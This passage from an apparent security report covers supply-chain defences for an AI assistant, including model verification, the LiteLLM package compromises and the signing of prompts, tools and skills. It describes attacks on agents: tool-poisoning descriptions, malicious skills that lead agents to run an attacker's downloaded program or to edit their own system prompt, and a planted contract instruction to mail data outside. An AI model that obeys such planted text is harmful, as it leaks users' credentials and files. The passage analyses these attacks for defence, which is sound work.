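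A digest of the quantising software identifies one program file, but someone with a different processor cannot work out from it how to build an equivalent. Sharif instead uses the error between the original and quantised weights in each layer, and suggests rejecting copies where it is unusually high. This could catch crude tampering, but Liu and Tsai regard it as the kind of check that their targeted edit evades.

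Error limits also seem poorly suited to detecting the attack by Egashira and colleagues, which Sharif lists among the threats. In its basic form, the attack moves the full-precision weights towards their quantised values, which tends to reduce the error. Liu and Tsai recommend adding the calibration file and the build settings to the draft. This would make exact reproduction possible, but it would not stop the attack either. Some other quantisation methods run on graphics processors and may not give repeatable results. For those, Liu and Tsai would fall back on hardware that attests which program ran.

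### Fine-tuned and merged models

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, raises the same question and affects more downloads. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21 percent of downloads on Hugging Face and quantised ones for 4 percent. Publishers there can name the model they started from, but this is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face name no parent. This matters for security because weaknesses pass from parent to child. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts developed against a parent model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models do.

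Repeating a fine-tuning run is much harder than repeating a quantisation. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that the same correct computation can give different results on different graphics processors, or even on the same one. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) avoided this problem by fixing the hardware type, the software and the order of operations. It reproduced all 2,100 training steps it tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The auditor needed the training data and complete saved states, including the optimiser's memory and the random-number generator. Training a 7-billion-weight model this way took 13 to 50 percent longer. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that anyone can repeat exactly on several kinds of hardware, but its main matrix operations ran several times slower than usual.

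Without the training data, a verifier can only compare weights. Bin Adil and Aamir sample a few hundred megabytes of a model and measure how closely it resembles possible parents. Their tool identified the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and linked none of 107 unrelated pairs. They describe a match as statistical consistency, not proof. A match is also weak evidence against tampering, since a model with a backdoor added by fine-tuning still has the parent its publisher names. At 4 bits or fewer, the tool cannot reliably distinguish a plain quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one, and the company would want to know which of these the volunteer's file is.

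A merged model combines the weights of several others, roughly as a weighted average. Anyone with the parent models and the exact recipe could in principle recompute the merge and compare digests. Some merging methods drop changes at random, so the publisher would also have to disclose the random seed. If the recipe is missing, Bin Adil and Aamir's method can estimate the proportions from a list of candidate parents. For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. These estimates are close enough to support the publisher's account of the parents, but far too coarse to rule out a small edit like the one that made a model give "hot" as the opposite of "hot".

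## Signing software packages and the builds that produce them

A verified model still needs software to run it, and the company gets most of that software from PyPI. Suppose its gateway is LiteLLM, which attackers compromised twice in 2026. In March, they stole credentials and uploaded malicious packages themselves. In October, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version. Several controls that would have stopped the March packages would have let the October release through.

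### March: packages uploaded with stolen credentials

The March attack began in another project, Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. Many projects run it in their build systems. According to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* (2026), a group called TeamPCP stole a privileged token from Trivy's build system in late February. Trivy's developers replaced their credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the group kept its access. On 19 March, it redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of a component that runs Trivy on GitHub. A tag is a label that a project can move to different code, so build systems that used one of the redirected tags received the attackers' code.

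JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's pipeline ran a malicious version of Trivy, which copied the pipeline's credentials. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the uploads bypassed the official release process and that the source code on GitHub stayed clean. Both versions hid malware in the gateway's server code. Version 1.82.8 also added a start-up hook, a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if no program imported LiteLLM. Proulx (2026) found that when somebody disclosed the attack on GitHub, the attackers used a compromised account to close the disclosure.

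### How many users the March packages reached

Accounts of the exposure differ by a factor of almost four in time and more than two in downloads.

| Source | Time available on PyPI | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| Daniel Hnyk, from PyPI's public download data | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

Hnyk's count appears in *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026), and the longer period comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). All three measure the time until PyPI quarantined the packages, which stopped people from installing them. LiteLLM also tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. This window is longer because it runs until 16:00, by which time LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

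The gap between 40 minutes and 2 hours 32 minutes is harder to explain. LiteLLM estimates that the package was quarantined at about 11:20, but PyPI's timeline puts the first user report at about 11:58. Neither organisation explains the difference. The download counts don't resolve it, because they work out at about 780 a minute over PyPI's period and 1,020 over Hnyk's, and both rates are plausible for a package normally installed about 1,700 times a minute. A company checking its own records should use the longest period, since replacing a few keys unnecessarily does much less harm than missing a stolen one.

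Downloads are also a poor measure of victims, because one company's build system can download the same package hundreds of times. In August, the security firm CloudSEK linked captured data to more than 2,500 organisations. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that the attack had compromised all of these organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, but The Hacker News (2026) describes the 434,000 as files that the attackers captured and warns that neither total is a victim count. According to CPO Magazine, CloudSEK calls the figures "reconstructed exposure" and does not claim that every listed organisation suffered a breach. Some of the exposure was real. TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys almost five months after the attack and found that they still worked.

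### October: a malicious release from the official pipeline

Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026) traces the October attack to a mistake in May. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds exact times for several steps. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. It removes the file but does not revoke the key. |
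| 10 October | An attacker enters the platform with the key and takes a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. |
| 10 October, 22:11–22:12 | The attacker runs build jobs that steal two maintainers' tokens, then deletes the records of those jobs. |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the release pipeline's protection and changes its source from "BerriAI/litellm" to the lookalike "Berri-AI/litellm". |
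| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI. |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images. |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release. |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reports the attack. |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release. |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package. |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed the container tags or pointed them back to clean images. |

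The agent platform needed a GitHub token so its agents could propose code changes. LiteLLM had given it the owner's unrestricted token instead of one limited to that job. The attacker first tried to get the pipeline change approved in the ordinary way. When the repository's strict approval rules prevented this, the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off.

LiteLLM normally required one authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve it. That week, it had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, allowing any two engineers to start and approve one. The attacker used one maintainer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

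The new package contained two start-up hooks. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, explains that one stole credentials, including the keys for AI providers that a LiteLLM gateway stores. The other launched a background program that stole credentials again every hour and could download and run new code. An affected user therefore had to clean or replace the machine before changing the keys, or the malware could steal the new ones. Martin reports about 49,000 downloads, citing the security firm Wiz. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

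### Which controls would have stopped each attack

The table judges each control from the point of view of a company that installs LiteLLM.

| Control | What it establishes | March | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with digests | The build receives the same bytes as at the last update | Stopped, unless the company updated during the attack | Stopped, unless the company updated during the attack |
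| Three-day delay before updating | Other people have had time to find malware | Stopped | Stopped |
| Trusted publishing | The project's registered release job uploaded the package | Probably stopped | Not stopped |
| Package attestation | A named build job produced the package | Stopped, if the installer required one | Not stopped |
| Signed container image | The project's key or release job signed the image | Not needed; official images were clean | Not stopped |
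| SLSA provenance | How and where a build platform made the package | Stopped, if the installer required it | Stopped only if it recorded the lookalike source and somebody checked |
| Bill of materials | Which components a product contains | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Independent rebuild | The package follows from the public source code | Stopped | Stopped |
| Approval on a separate device | Someone with the device approved the release | Not stopped, because the upload bypassed approval | Perhaps stopped |

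### Lock files

A lock file lists every package an application needs, including indirect dependencies, with the exact version and the digest of each permitted file. During a build, the installer hashes each download and rejects any file whose digest is not on the list. The `pip freeze` command lists versions without digests, so PyPI does not count its output as a lock file.

In the March attack, LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build used fixed package versions. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the latest version. Even a company that had never chosen LiteLLM could receive it through another package. Willison reports Hnyk's finding that 88 percent of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. Developers of such packages often allow a range of LiteLLM versions so that their package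 works alongside others. The company that builds the final application therefore needs its own lock file.

A lock file doesn't show that the files it lists are safe. If engineers update it during an attack, it will record the malicious package's digest, and later builds will install the malware until someone changes the file. But the risk is much smaller than without a lock file. The October package was on PyPI for about 103 minutes. A company that built its gateway every hour from the latest packages would almost certainly have installed it. If it had instead updated its lock file once that week, at a random time, the chance would have been 103 out of 10,080 minutes, or about 1 percent.

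The same rule should apply to the tools that a build runs. If LiteLLM's pipeline had accepted only a known digest of Trivy, it would have rejected the altered scanner. PyPI recommends that projects using GitHub refer to a tool by its commit identifier instead of a tag. An attacker can move a tag to new code but can't do the same with an existing identifier, because it is computed from the contents.

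### Waiting before an update

Package installers can also refuse versions that were published too recently. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. The October release was on PyPI for less than two hours, the March releases for less than three hours even by PyPI's estimate, and the November agent-framework releases for less than one hour. The altered version of Telnyx, another package attacked in March, was available for 3 hours 42 minutes. A one-day delay would have been enough to avoid all of these releases.

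However, a delay also holds back security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can work out from a public fix how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. For the most severe flaws, it now gives fixes to users of a private registry before it publishes them. A company without access to that registry receives the fix at the same time as the attackers, so a three-day wait could leave its gateway open to a known attack throughout that time.

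PyPI's answer is to combine the delay with a scanner for known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the delay for security fixes by default. This seems a sensible rule for the company too, provided an engineer reads the changes in any update that skips the delay. LiteLLM's gateway is directly exposed to requests, so serious flaws in it are more urgent than flaws in, say, a package that formats dates.

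A delay also relies on somebody else finding the malware. In March, 13 users reported the packages to PyPI, and some of them had presumably installed one. If everybody waited three days, there would be fewer such reports. Researchers also scan new uploads, though, and one reported the October release within half an hour. Attackers could adapt by writing malware that does nothing for a week. The fake Postmark connector was harmless for 15 versions, so waiting three days after each release would have helped only if somebody had examined the sixteenth during that time.

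### Trusted publishing and package attestations

Many projects upload releases to PyPI with a stored token that works until somebody revokes it. Trusted publishing removes the need for this token. The project registers with PyPI the repository and release job that may publish its package. At each release, the job proves its identity with a short-lived token from GitHub or another supported platform. If that identity matches the registered one, PyPI issues an upload token that expires within minutes.

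An upload token stolen from LiteLLM's pipeline would therefore have been useless a few hours later. For this protection to work, the project must delete its old upload tokens, which would otherwise remain valid, and keep third-party tools out of the job that is allowed to request an identity token. A malicious scanner running in that job could request a fresh token and publish a package at once.

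*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide that Mozilla.ai published after the March attack, recommends trusted publishing because it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". This is a fair description for attacks that use stolen upload tokens. LiteLLM had adopted trusted publishing after March, according to PyPI, but this did not prevent the October release because the attacker had taken control of the release pipeline, and PyPI was supposed to accept that pipeline's uploads.

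Trusted publishing also lets a project attach an attestation to each package that links the package's digest to the job that built it. The job signs the attestation with the same kind of short-lived key used in keyless model signing. Trusted publishing restricts who can upload a package, and the attestation lets users check the package's origin themselves.

In March, the attackers did not upload their packages through a LiteLLM release job, so they could not have supplied a matching attestation. A build that required one would have rejected the packages. The company can require attestations only from projects that attest every release, and it must treat a missing attestation as a failure. In October, however, a genuine release job produced the malicious package and could have issued a genuine attestation for it.

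### The agent-framework compromise

The November attack on Microsoft's agent-framework looks more like the March case, since the first malicious version also seems to have bypassed the project's normal release process. Besides the missing file and the missing GitHub release, McCarthy, Piper and Read noticed another sign of this, which is that 1.26.1 still relied on the previous version of a companion package, even though Microsoft publishes matching versions of the two together.

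They had not confirmed the cause by 17 November. They found no link to an attack earlier in the year, in which attackers used a stolen PyPI token to compromise another Microsoft package, durabletask. The evidence is consistent with either a stolen token or a hijacked PyPI account.

The attack also exposed a weakness in short-lived credentials. The second malicious version, 1.26.2, looked for GitHub build jobs that were allowed to request identity tokens and requested tokens for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. If a company had set Azure to trust that job, the attacker could exchange the token for access to the company's account without finding a stored password. Running unknown code in a pipeline is therefore unsafe even after long-lived keys have been removed. The company should let only the jobs that need identity tokens request them, and install as few packages as possible in those jobs.

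### Signed container images

After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its container images with a stored key, using Sigstore's cosign tool. It told users to fetch the public key from a fixed commit so that an intruder could not replace the key by changing a file on GitHub. Users who follow these instructions can detect an image that someone altered in the registry or built without access to LiteLLM's signing key.

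The October pipeline had access to the signing key and signed the malicious release as it would have signed any other, so the release would have passed a correctly performed signature check. LiteLLM replaced the key on 23 October and moved to keyless signing on 15 November, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3.

The move to keyless signing would probably not have stopped the October release. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces LiteLLM's 4 December instructions for checking that a signature belongs to the release job on the main branch of its "project-releaser" repository. In October, the attacker overrode the pipeline's branch protection and then altered the pipeline. If that was the same branch, the malicious image would have carried the identity that users now check for.

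Containers need fixed digests as much as packages do. The tags LiteLLM had to remove or redirect in October included "latest" and "main-stable". A server that fetched either tag between 11:46 and 14:20 may have received the malicious image, but one that requested an earlier image by its digest would still have received that earlier image.

### SLSA build levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is an OpenSSF standard that grades how well a build's provenance can resist forgery. Its build track has three levels above zero:

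| Level | Requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies provenance describing how it built the artefact | Helps to find mistakes, but anyone can forge it |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | Somebody who only alters or uploads a file cannot forge it |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build's own steps | Malicious code inside a build cannot forge it |

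Level 3 matters because pipelines run so much third-party code. At a lower level, a malicious scanner like the altered Trivy might be able to copy the key that signs the provenance. At level 3, the scanner could still tamper with the package during the build, but it could not make the package appear to come from somewhere else.

The October attack did not require any forgery. LiteLLM's release job really ran, on the usual platform, and took its source code from the wrong place. A level 3 platform would have described that build accurately. Its provenance might have looked like this:

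```
                     Expected                    October release
Build platform       GitHub                      GitHub
Release job          BerriAI/project-releaser    BerriAI/project-releaser
Source code          BerriAI/litellm             Berri-AI/litellm
```

A program that compared the source line with the expected value would have rejected the package because of the extra hyphen. However, the provenance may not contain that line, because the release job was in one repository and fetched LiteLLM's code from another, and SLSA does not require provenance to list everything a build fetches. LiteLLM would have to make its pipeline record the source repository in a way that the pipeline's own steps could not falsify, and users would have to check that record.

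SLSA may be more useful to the company for its own builds. If the malicious agent-framework package had stolen the token that uploads the assistant's container image, the attacker could have uploaded an altered image. But production servers that accepted only images with level 3 provenance from the company's build job would have refused to run it.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a product's components with their versions, suppliers and often digests. The two common formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. Both can also describe AI models, including their parent model, training data and licence.

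Such a list would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack. For a product built with the October release, it would have named LiteLLM 1.107.0, which at the time looked like any other new version. The list helps afterwards, when the company reads about a package and wants to know which of its products contain it. If every image has a searchable list, finding them takes minutes, even if the package came in through three others.

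The list can still omit software that is used only during the build. An ordinary bill of materials for LiteLLM would not have mentioned Trivy, because Trivy was a tool in LiteLLM's pipeline and not part of the product. Similarly, a malicious package that a build installs only for testing can steal the build system's keys and leave no trace in the finished image. The company should therefore record what each build job installed as well as what it shipped.

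For the assistant's model, the list should contain the digests of the weights, tokeniser and chat template, the quantisation settings, and the parent model. If somebody discovers a backdoor in the parent, the company can use the list to find every model derived from it. The entries about parents and training data are only as reliable as the publisher's statements, even when signed.

### Independent rebuilds

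In both attacks, the published package differed from LiteLLM's public source code. Anyone who rebuilt the package from the official repository would have produced a clean version and noticed the difference. After March, LiteLLM similarly compared earlier releases, the audited packages between versions 1.78.0 and 1.82.6, with the corresponding code on GitHub.

Singh describes how the security firm SafeDep compared the October release's source archive with the public code. The archive matched a public commit from that morning except for five edited files. Four of the edits also appear in legitimate releases. The fifth added one line that made the build include a folder containing the malware. Neither the line nor the folder appears in any public commit.

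Telling malicious releases from honest ones would have been harder with an automatic rule than it was for the researchers. The tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to an earlier commit, in which the version number was 1.108.0. A rebuilder who started from the tag and required an exact match would have rejected the malicious release, but might well have rejected honest ones too, because the harmless edits also make a release differ from its public source. LiteLLM also contains compiled code, which can vary with the build machine, as quantised weights do. The project would have to make its honest releases reproducible before a mismatch could be treated as a sign of tampering.

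Rebuilding also can't expose malware that is already in the official source code. The October attacker had owner-level access and could have put the malware in the official repository, so a rebuild would have contained it too. But the change would then have been public, and other developers might have noticed it.

The company can build its most sensitive packages, such as the gateway, from a commit its engineers have reviewed, without waiting for a network of rebuilders. LiteLLM confirms that users who installed from its GitHub source in March were unaffected. Doing this for several hundred packages would take a lot of work, so a lock file and a delay are more practical for the rest.

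### Approval on a separate device

Two-person approval failed in October because the attacker held two people's tokens. The older rule, which required the device in LiteLLM's office, would have been harder to satisfy from outside, but Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. Wang believes the attacker used separate tokens instead because changing the rules would have left more conspicuous log entries.

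A stronger design would put the rule where the owner of the GitHub organisation cannot change it. For example, the device could hold a signing key that never leaves it, and users could require every package to carry both the device's signature and the pipeline's. An attacker with every GitHub token still could not produce the device's signature. LiteLLM would need a spare device and a procedure for replacing a lost one, and users would have to set up their own checks.

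The person with the device must also know what they are approving. If the screen shows only "release 1.107.0", they will probably approve it, and even someone who sees the full repository name could miss a one-hyphen difference. The approval screen should highlight changes to the pipeline since the last release, or a program should compare the source with a fixed value before requesting approval. The company can apply the same rules to its own releases, where it controls both the pipeline and the servers that check the result.

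### Revoking exposed keys

Both attacks depended on credentials that their owners already knew were at risk. Trivy's developers knew about the theft but left some of their credentials active, and LiteLLM marked its exposed master key for revocation but did not revoke it. If Trivy had revoked every credential on 1 March, TeamPCP would have lost the access it used on 19 March. If LiteLLM had revoked the master key at any time between 27 May and 10 October, the attacker could not have used it to enter the agent platform.

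Deleting a key from a public file is not enough, because someone may already have copied it. A company needs a list of every key and where it works, and it should test each old key after replacing it to confirm that it no longer works. In Beaumont's test, the organisation whose keys still worked in August had insisted that it had replaced them.

Victims of a malicious package have little time to find their affected machines and cancel the keys on them. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the October upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. PyPI had quarantined the package after 1 hour 43 minutes, so a company that heard of the attack at that moment had less than three hours to respond.

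## Signing prompts, tool definitions and agent skills

The controls on LiteLLM's releases protect code, but the assistant also depends on text files that change what it does. Suppose its system prompt contains the sentence "Send contracts only to addresses in the staff directory." Anyone who can edit the prompt template can delete the word "only", and the assistant may then mail contracts elsewhere, even though no code or weights have changed. If the company reviews code changes but lets people edit prompts on an administration page without review, an attacker will edit the prompt instead of the code.

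Skills, the folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent how to do a task, carry the same risk. The agent reads the main file, usually called SKILL.md, and opens the other files when it needs them. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill's text from the agent's authority. If the agent can read files and run commands, a malicious skill can make it do both without exploiting a software bug.

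### How tool descriptions reach the model

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to link AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A program that offers tools is an MCP server, and the assistant's application code is the client. The client requests the server's list of tools and receives a name, a description and an input schema for each. The e-mail tool's schema would list a recipient and a message. The application then adds these definitions to the text that the model reads.

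Tool descriptions from an outside server enter the prompt, and the model may follow instructions in them. In tool poisoning, an attacker writes such instructions into a description. For example, the description of a translation tool could tell the model to include the full contract with every request, even when the employee wants only one clause translated. The server can also show engineers a harmless description while they decide whether to approve the tool, then change it a month later.

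In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a version of the standard in which servers specify how long a client may keep the tool list before fetching it again. This saves requests, but it does not lock the client to the approved version, because when the time is up the client receives whatever the server then offers.

### Malicious skills in public registries

On 6 August 2026, the security company Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. More than 30 percent of the dangerous ones got the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw to download files from an attacker's server and run them. One skill contained instructions for the agent to edit its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anybody deleted it.

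The best-documented case involves copies of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker cloned the Paperclip project on 2 July under a similar name. The cloned skills appeared on skills.sh, Vercel's skill registry, on 5 July, still identical to the originals. On 11 July, the attacker placed the same malicious setup guide in seven locations, with instructions for agents to fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and access tokens and sent what it found to the attacker.

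The main skill files did not contain this command. They described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the guide when it had to install or start Paperclip. The guide also called the attacker's copy the only supported version and warned against the genuine package.

The attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI in the same month. Other people spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed online for about three weeks after they turned malicious. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting them.

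By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip copies. Like package downloads, installs are a poor guide to the number of victims, and this total combines installs of several skills that refer to one another. The setup guide also did harm only if an agent opened and followed it. Zenity's announcement also describes an unnamed malicious skill with over 250,000 installs that went undetected for "several months". The Paperclip copies were online for only four weeks, so either this was a different skill or the period is wrong. Zenity had a reason to stress the danger because it launched a skill-testing service the same day, but the quick removals by two other companies support its main finding.

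Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17 percent of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports that the security company ESET found just over 3,000 malicious skills among roughly 900,000, or about 0.3 percent, and considered around 25,000 suspicious. The samples come from different periods and probably different registries, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for the registry the company uses.

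Scanners are less effective against malicious skills than against ordinary malware. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes a February campaign of more than 30 malicious skills, many of which relied on prompt injection, which classical malware scanners often miss. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security firm AIR got a fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and says it reached 26,000 agents. AIR's skill was harmless, so the scanners were not necessarily wrong to pass it. But a skill can pass scans and gain many users before it turns malicious, as the Paperclip copies did.

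Zenity's service tests skills much as a dynamic scanner tests models. It runs each skill with a live agent in an isolated environment that contains fake credentials. This can expose a program that the skill downloads from elsewhere.

### Signing a text step by step

Signing a tool definition takes six steps:

1. The engineers put the text into a canonical form, a fixed layout that gives the same bytes on every computer. MCP definitions use JSON, a text format for structured data, and different programs can write the same JSON differently. For example, JavaScript writes the number 1.0 as 1, while Python keeps 1.0. A standard called JCS sorts the fields, removes the spaces between them and fixes how to write numbers.
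2. A hash function computes the digest of these bytes.
3. A reviewer approves the text, and an authorised person or build job signs it.
4. The application records the approved digest together with the name of the tool and its server. This is called pinning.
5. Before loading the definition, the application repeats the first two steps on the text it has received. It then checks the signature, the signer's identity and the pinned digest.
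6. If the digest has changed, the application stops using the tool and shows a reviewer the old and new texts side by side. It pins the new digest only after the reviewer has approved it.

Here is an example with invented, shortened digests:

```
Version                     Description                               Digest
Approved                    Sends an e-mail.                          5be2a1c7
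Fields in another order     Sends an e-mail.                          5be2a1c7
Changed                     Sends an e-mail. Also copy the archive.   d04f93e8
```

The canonical form has to be exact. *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), a draft for MCP tools, adds a label for the type of document to the signed data, so that nobody can pass off a signature on one kind of document as a signature on another. The signed data also includes the label's length, which the draft gives correctly as 35 bytes in one place and wrongly as 38 in another. Two programs that followed different passages would reject each other's signatures.

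The canonical form of a prompt template must keep everything the model will read. If the signature check ignored comments but the application sent them to the model, an attacker could hide instructions in them. The reviewer's screen should also display invisible characters, because the model receives them. The signature covers only the template, and the application then adds an employee's question and retrieved passages, which are unsigned.

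A skill needs a signature that covers its whole folder. If the company had approved the Paperclip copies on 8 July and pinned every file, the change on 11 July would have triggered a new review. If it had first installed them on 12 July, it would have pinned the malicious version. It would then have been safe only if the real Paperclip project signed its skills and the company required that signature, or if a reviewer had noticed the command in the setup guide. Reviewers should be wary of any skill that downloads and runs a program, because its author can replace the program later without changing any file in the folder.

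The code behind a tool can also change while its definition stays the same. The fake Postmark connector could begin copying e-mails without changing its description. If the company installs a tool as a package, it has to pin the package as well as the definition. If the tool runs on somebody else's server, the company can't hash the code, just as it can't hash the weights of a hosted model.

### The MCPS draft

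*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a security layer for MCP that would standardise much of this. Clients and servers would have signed identities, called Agent Passports, and would sign every message. Each message would contain a random number and a timestamp so that an attacker could not record and resend it. Authors could sign their tool definitions, and clients would pin the digests. If a digest changed, the client would alert the user, reject the tool or accept the change, depending on its settings.

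The draft has five trust levels, from 0 (no verification) to 4. It requires signed tool definitions only at level 3 and above, where the default response to a changed digest is to reject the tool. Software without MCPS would continue to work, which makes adoption easier. But a client that accepts level 0 connections gets no protection on those connections, so the company would have to set a minimum level.

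The pinning rules leave two gaps. If a client has no digest for a tool, it stores the first one it sees. A malicious server could therefore add a tool with a new name, and its description would enter the prompt without a change alert. The company can close this gap by pinning the whole list of tools and reviewing additions. The draft also describes its signatures as covering the full tool object, but the March version signs only the name, description, input schema and author's web origin. MCP tools can carry other labels, such as hints about their behaviour, and a server could change those without changing the digest. *Tool Signing Specification v1* avoids this by signing everything except the signature field.

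As with models and packages, a valid signature does not make a tool safe. Sharif warns that a malicious operator can sign a poisoned definition.

### Authenticated prompts and workflows

Two other proposals add a check on what an agent is allowed to do. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, start from the fact that an agent breaks a request into smaller prompts. In their system, each prompt carries a signature, a link to the prompt it came from, the original request and a policy, which is a list of permissions and limits. When the agent derives a new prompt, the system combines the policies of the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation:

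```
allowed(new) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)
denied(new)  = denied(parent)  ∪ denied(tool)  ∪ denied(organisation)
```

The new prompt may do only what all three policies allow, and a ban in any of them blocks an action. Each step in the chain can therefore remove permissions but never add them. If an employee's request does not permit access to payroll files, no prompt derived from it can permit that access, whatever instructions the model has read on a web page.

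The system also protects the record of the session. After every step, it computes a new digest H from the previous one, the signature s on the request for that step, and the result r:

```
H(n+1) = SHA-256( H(n), s, r )
```

If somebody later inserts a false entry, such as a line that makes the user an administrator, the digests no longer match.

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) applies the same idea to every call between agents, tools, models and data sources. The caller signs the call and its policy. A checkpoint at the receiving end verifies the signature, works out the effective policy and runs or refuses the operation. A policy can also require signed evidence of an earlier step, for example that somebody has removed personal details from a file before the agent exports it.

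| | MCPS | Authenticated prompts | Authenticated workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries a signature | Messages, tool definitions | Prompts with their origin and policy | Calls with their policy, and results |
| Response to a forbidden action | Outside its scope | Refusal | Refusal |
| Tests | None in the March draft | Six categories of attack; number of attacks not given | 174 cases, from 18 variants of 11 attacks |
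| Result | – | All detected, no false alarms | All detected, no false alarms |
| Added time | Not given | 1.8% | Under 1 ms for a local call; 150–500 ms more with a model-based check |
| Who ran the tests | – | Rajagopalan and Rao | Rajagopalan and Rao |

The low overhead is plausible, because making and checking a signature together took about 0.2 milliseconds. The perfect detection rates are much weaker evidence. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, whose platform runs the system for authenticated prompts, and nobody independent took part in the tests. The 174 cases include the same attacks repeated on different software frameworks. The designers of the defence chose the 18 attack variants, so these were not a random sample. Even if they had been, detecting all 18 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 15 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

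Rajagopalan and Rao withhold the full details of the evaluation in their paper on authenticated prompts. Defence against one of the six attack categories, rephrased versions of a forbidden request, depends on an optional check in which a model compares the current prompt with the original. They class this check as advisory. In one of their worked examples, a ban on file names containing "credential" blocks "cred.txt", which ordinary matching rules would allow because the name does not contain the whole word.

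### Does this give deterministic security?

Both papers claim to make security deterministic, so that an attacker would have to break the cryptography rather than find a clever prompt. To test this claim, suppose a supplier's contract contains a planted instruction to mail the contract list to an outside address.

| Step | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks a question about the contract | Signature on the request | Passes |
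| The document store returns the contract | Signature on the result, entry in the record | Passes, because the store returned the file it held |
| The model follows the planted text and writes an e-mail call | Signature on the call | Passes, because the agent's own software signs it |
| The e-mail tool receives the call | Policy | Fails only if the policy forbids this recipient |

The planted text can influence the model without being signed. The digests correctly record the poisoned contract, and the agent's key then signs the call that the attacker wanted. Only the policy can stop the e-mail. If it allows any recipient, the attack succeeds even though the cryptography has worked correctly.

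Policy enforcement is deterministic, so the checkpoint always returns the same decision for the same call and rules, and persuasive wording cannot change it. This is an advantage over a filter that has to estimate whether a text is hostile. But a list of approved recipients in the application code, as in the threat model for the assistant, gives the same protection against this attack without signed prompts. The signatures add protection when an attacker can forge calls, alter them in transit or replace the policy.

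Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system cannot tell whether a policy is complete or correct, and call writing good policies its biggest limitation. Some harms are also hard to express as forbidden actions. For example, if the planted text gets the model to omit a penalty clause from its summary, the agent makes no unusual call, and the employee receives a wrong answer even though every signature check passed.

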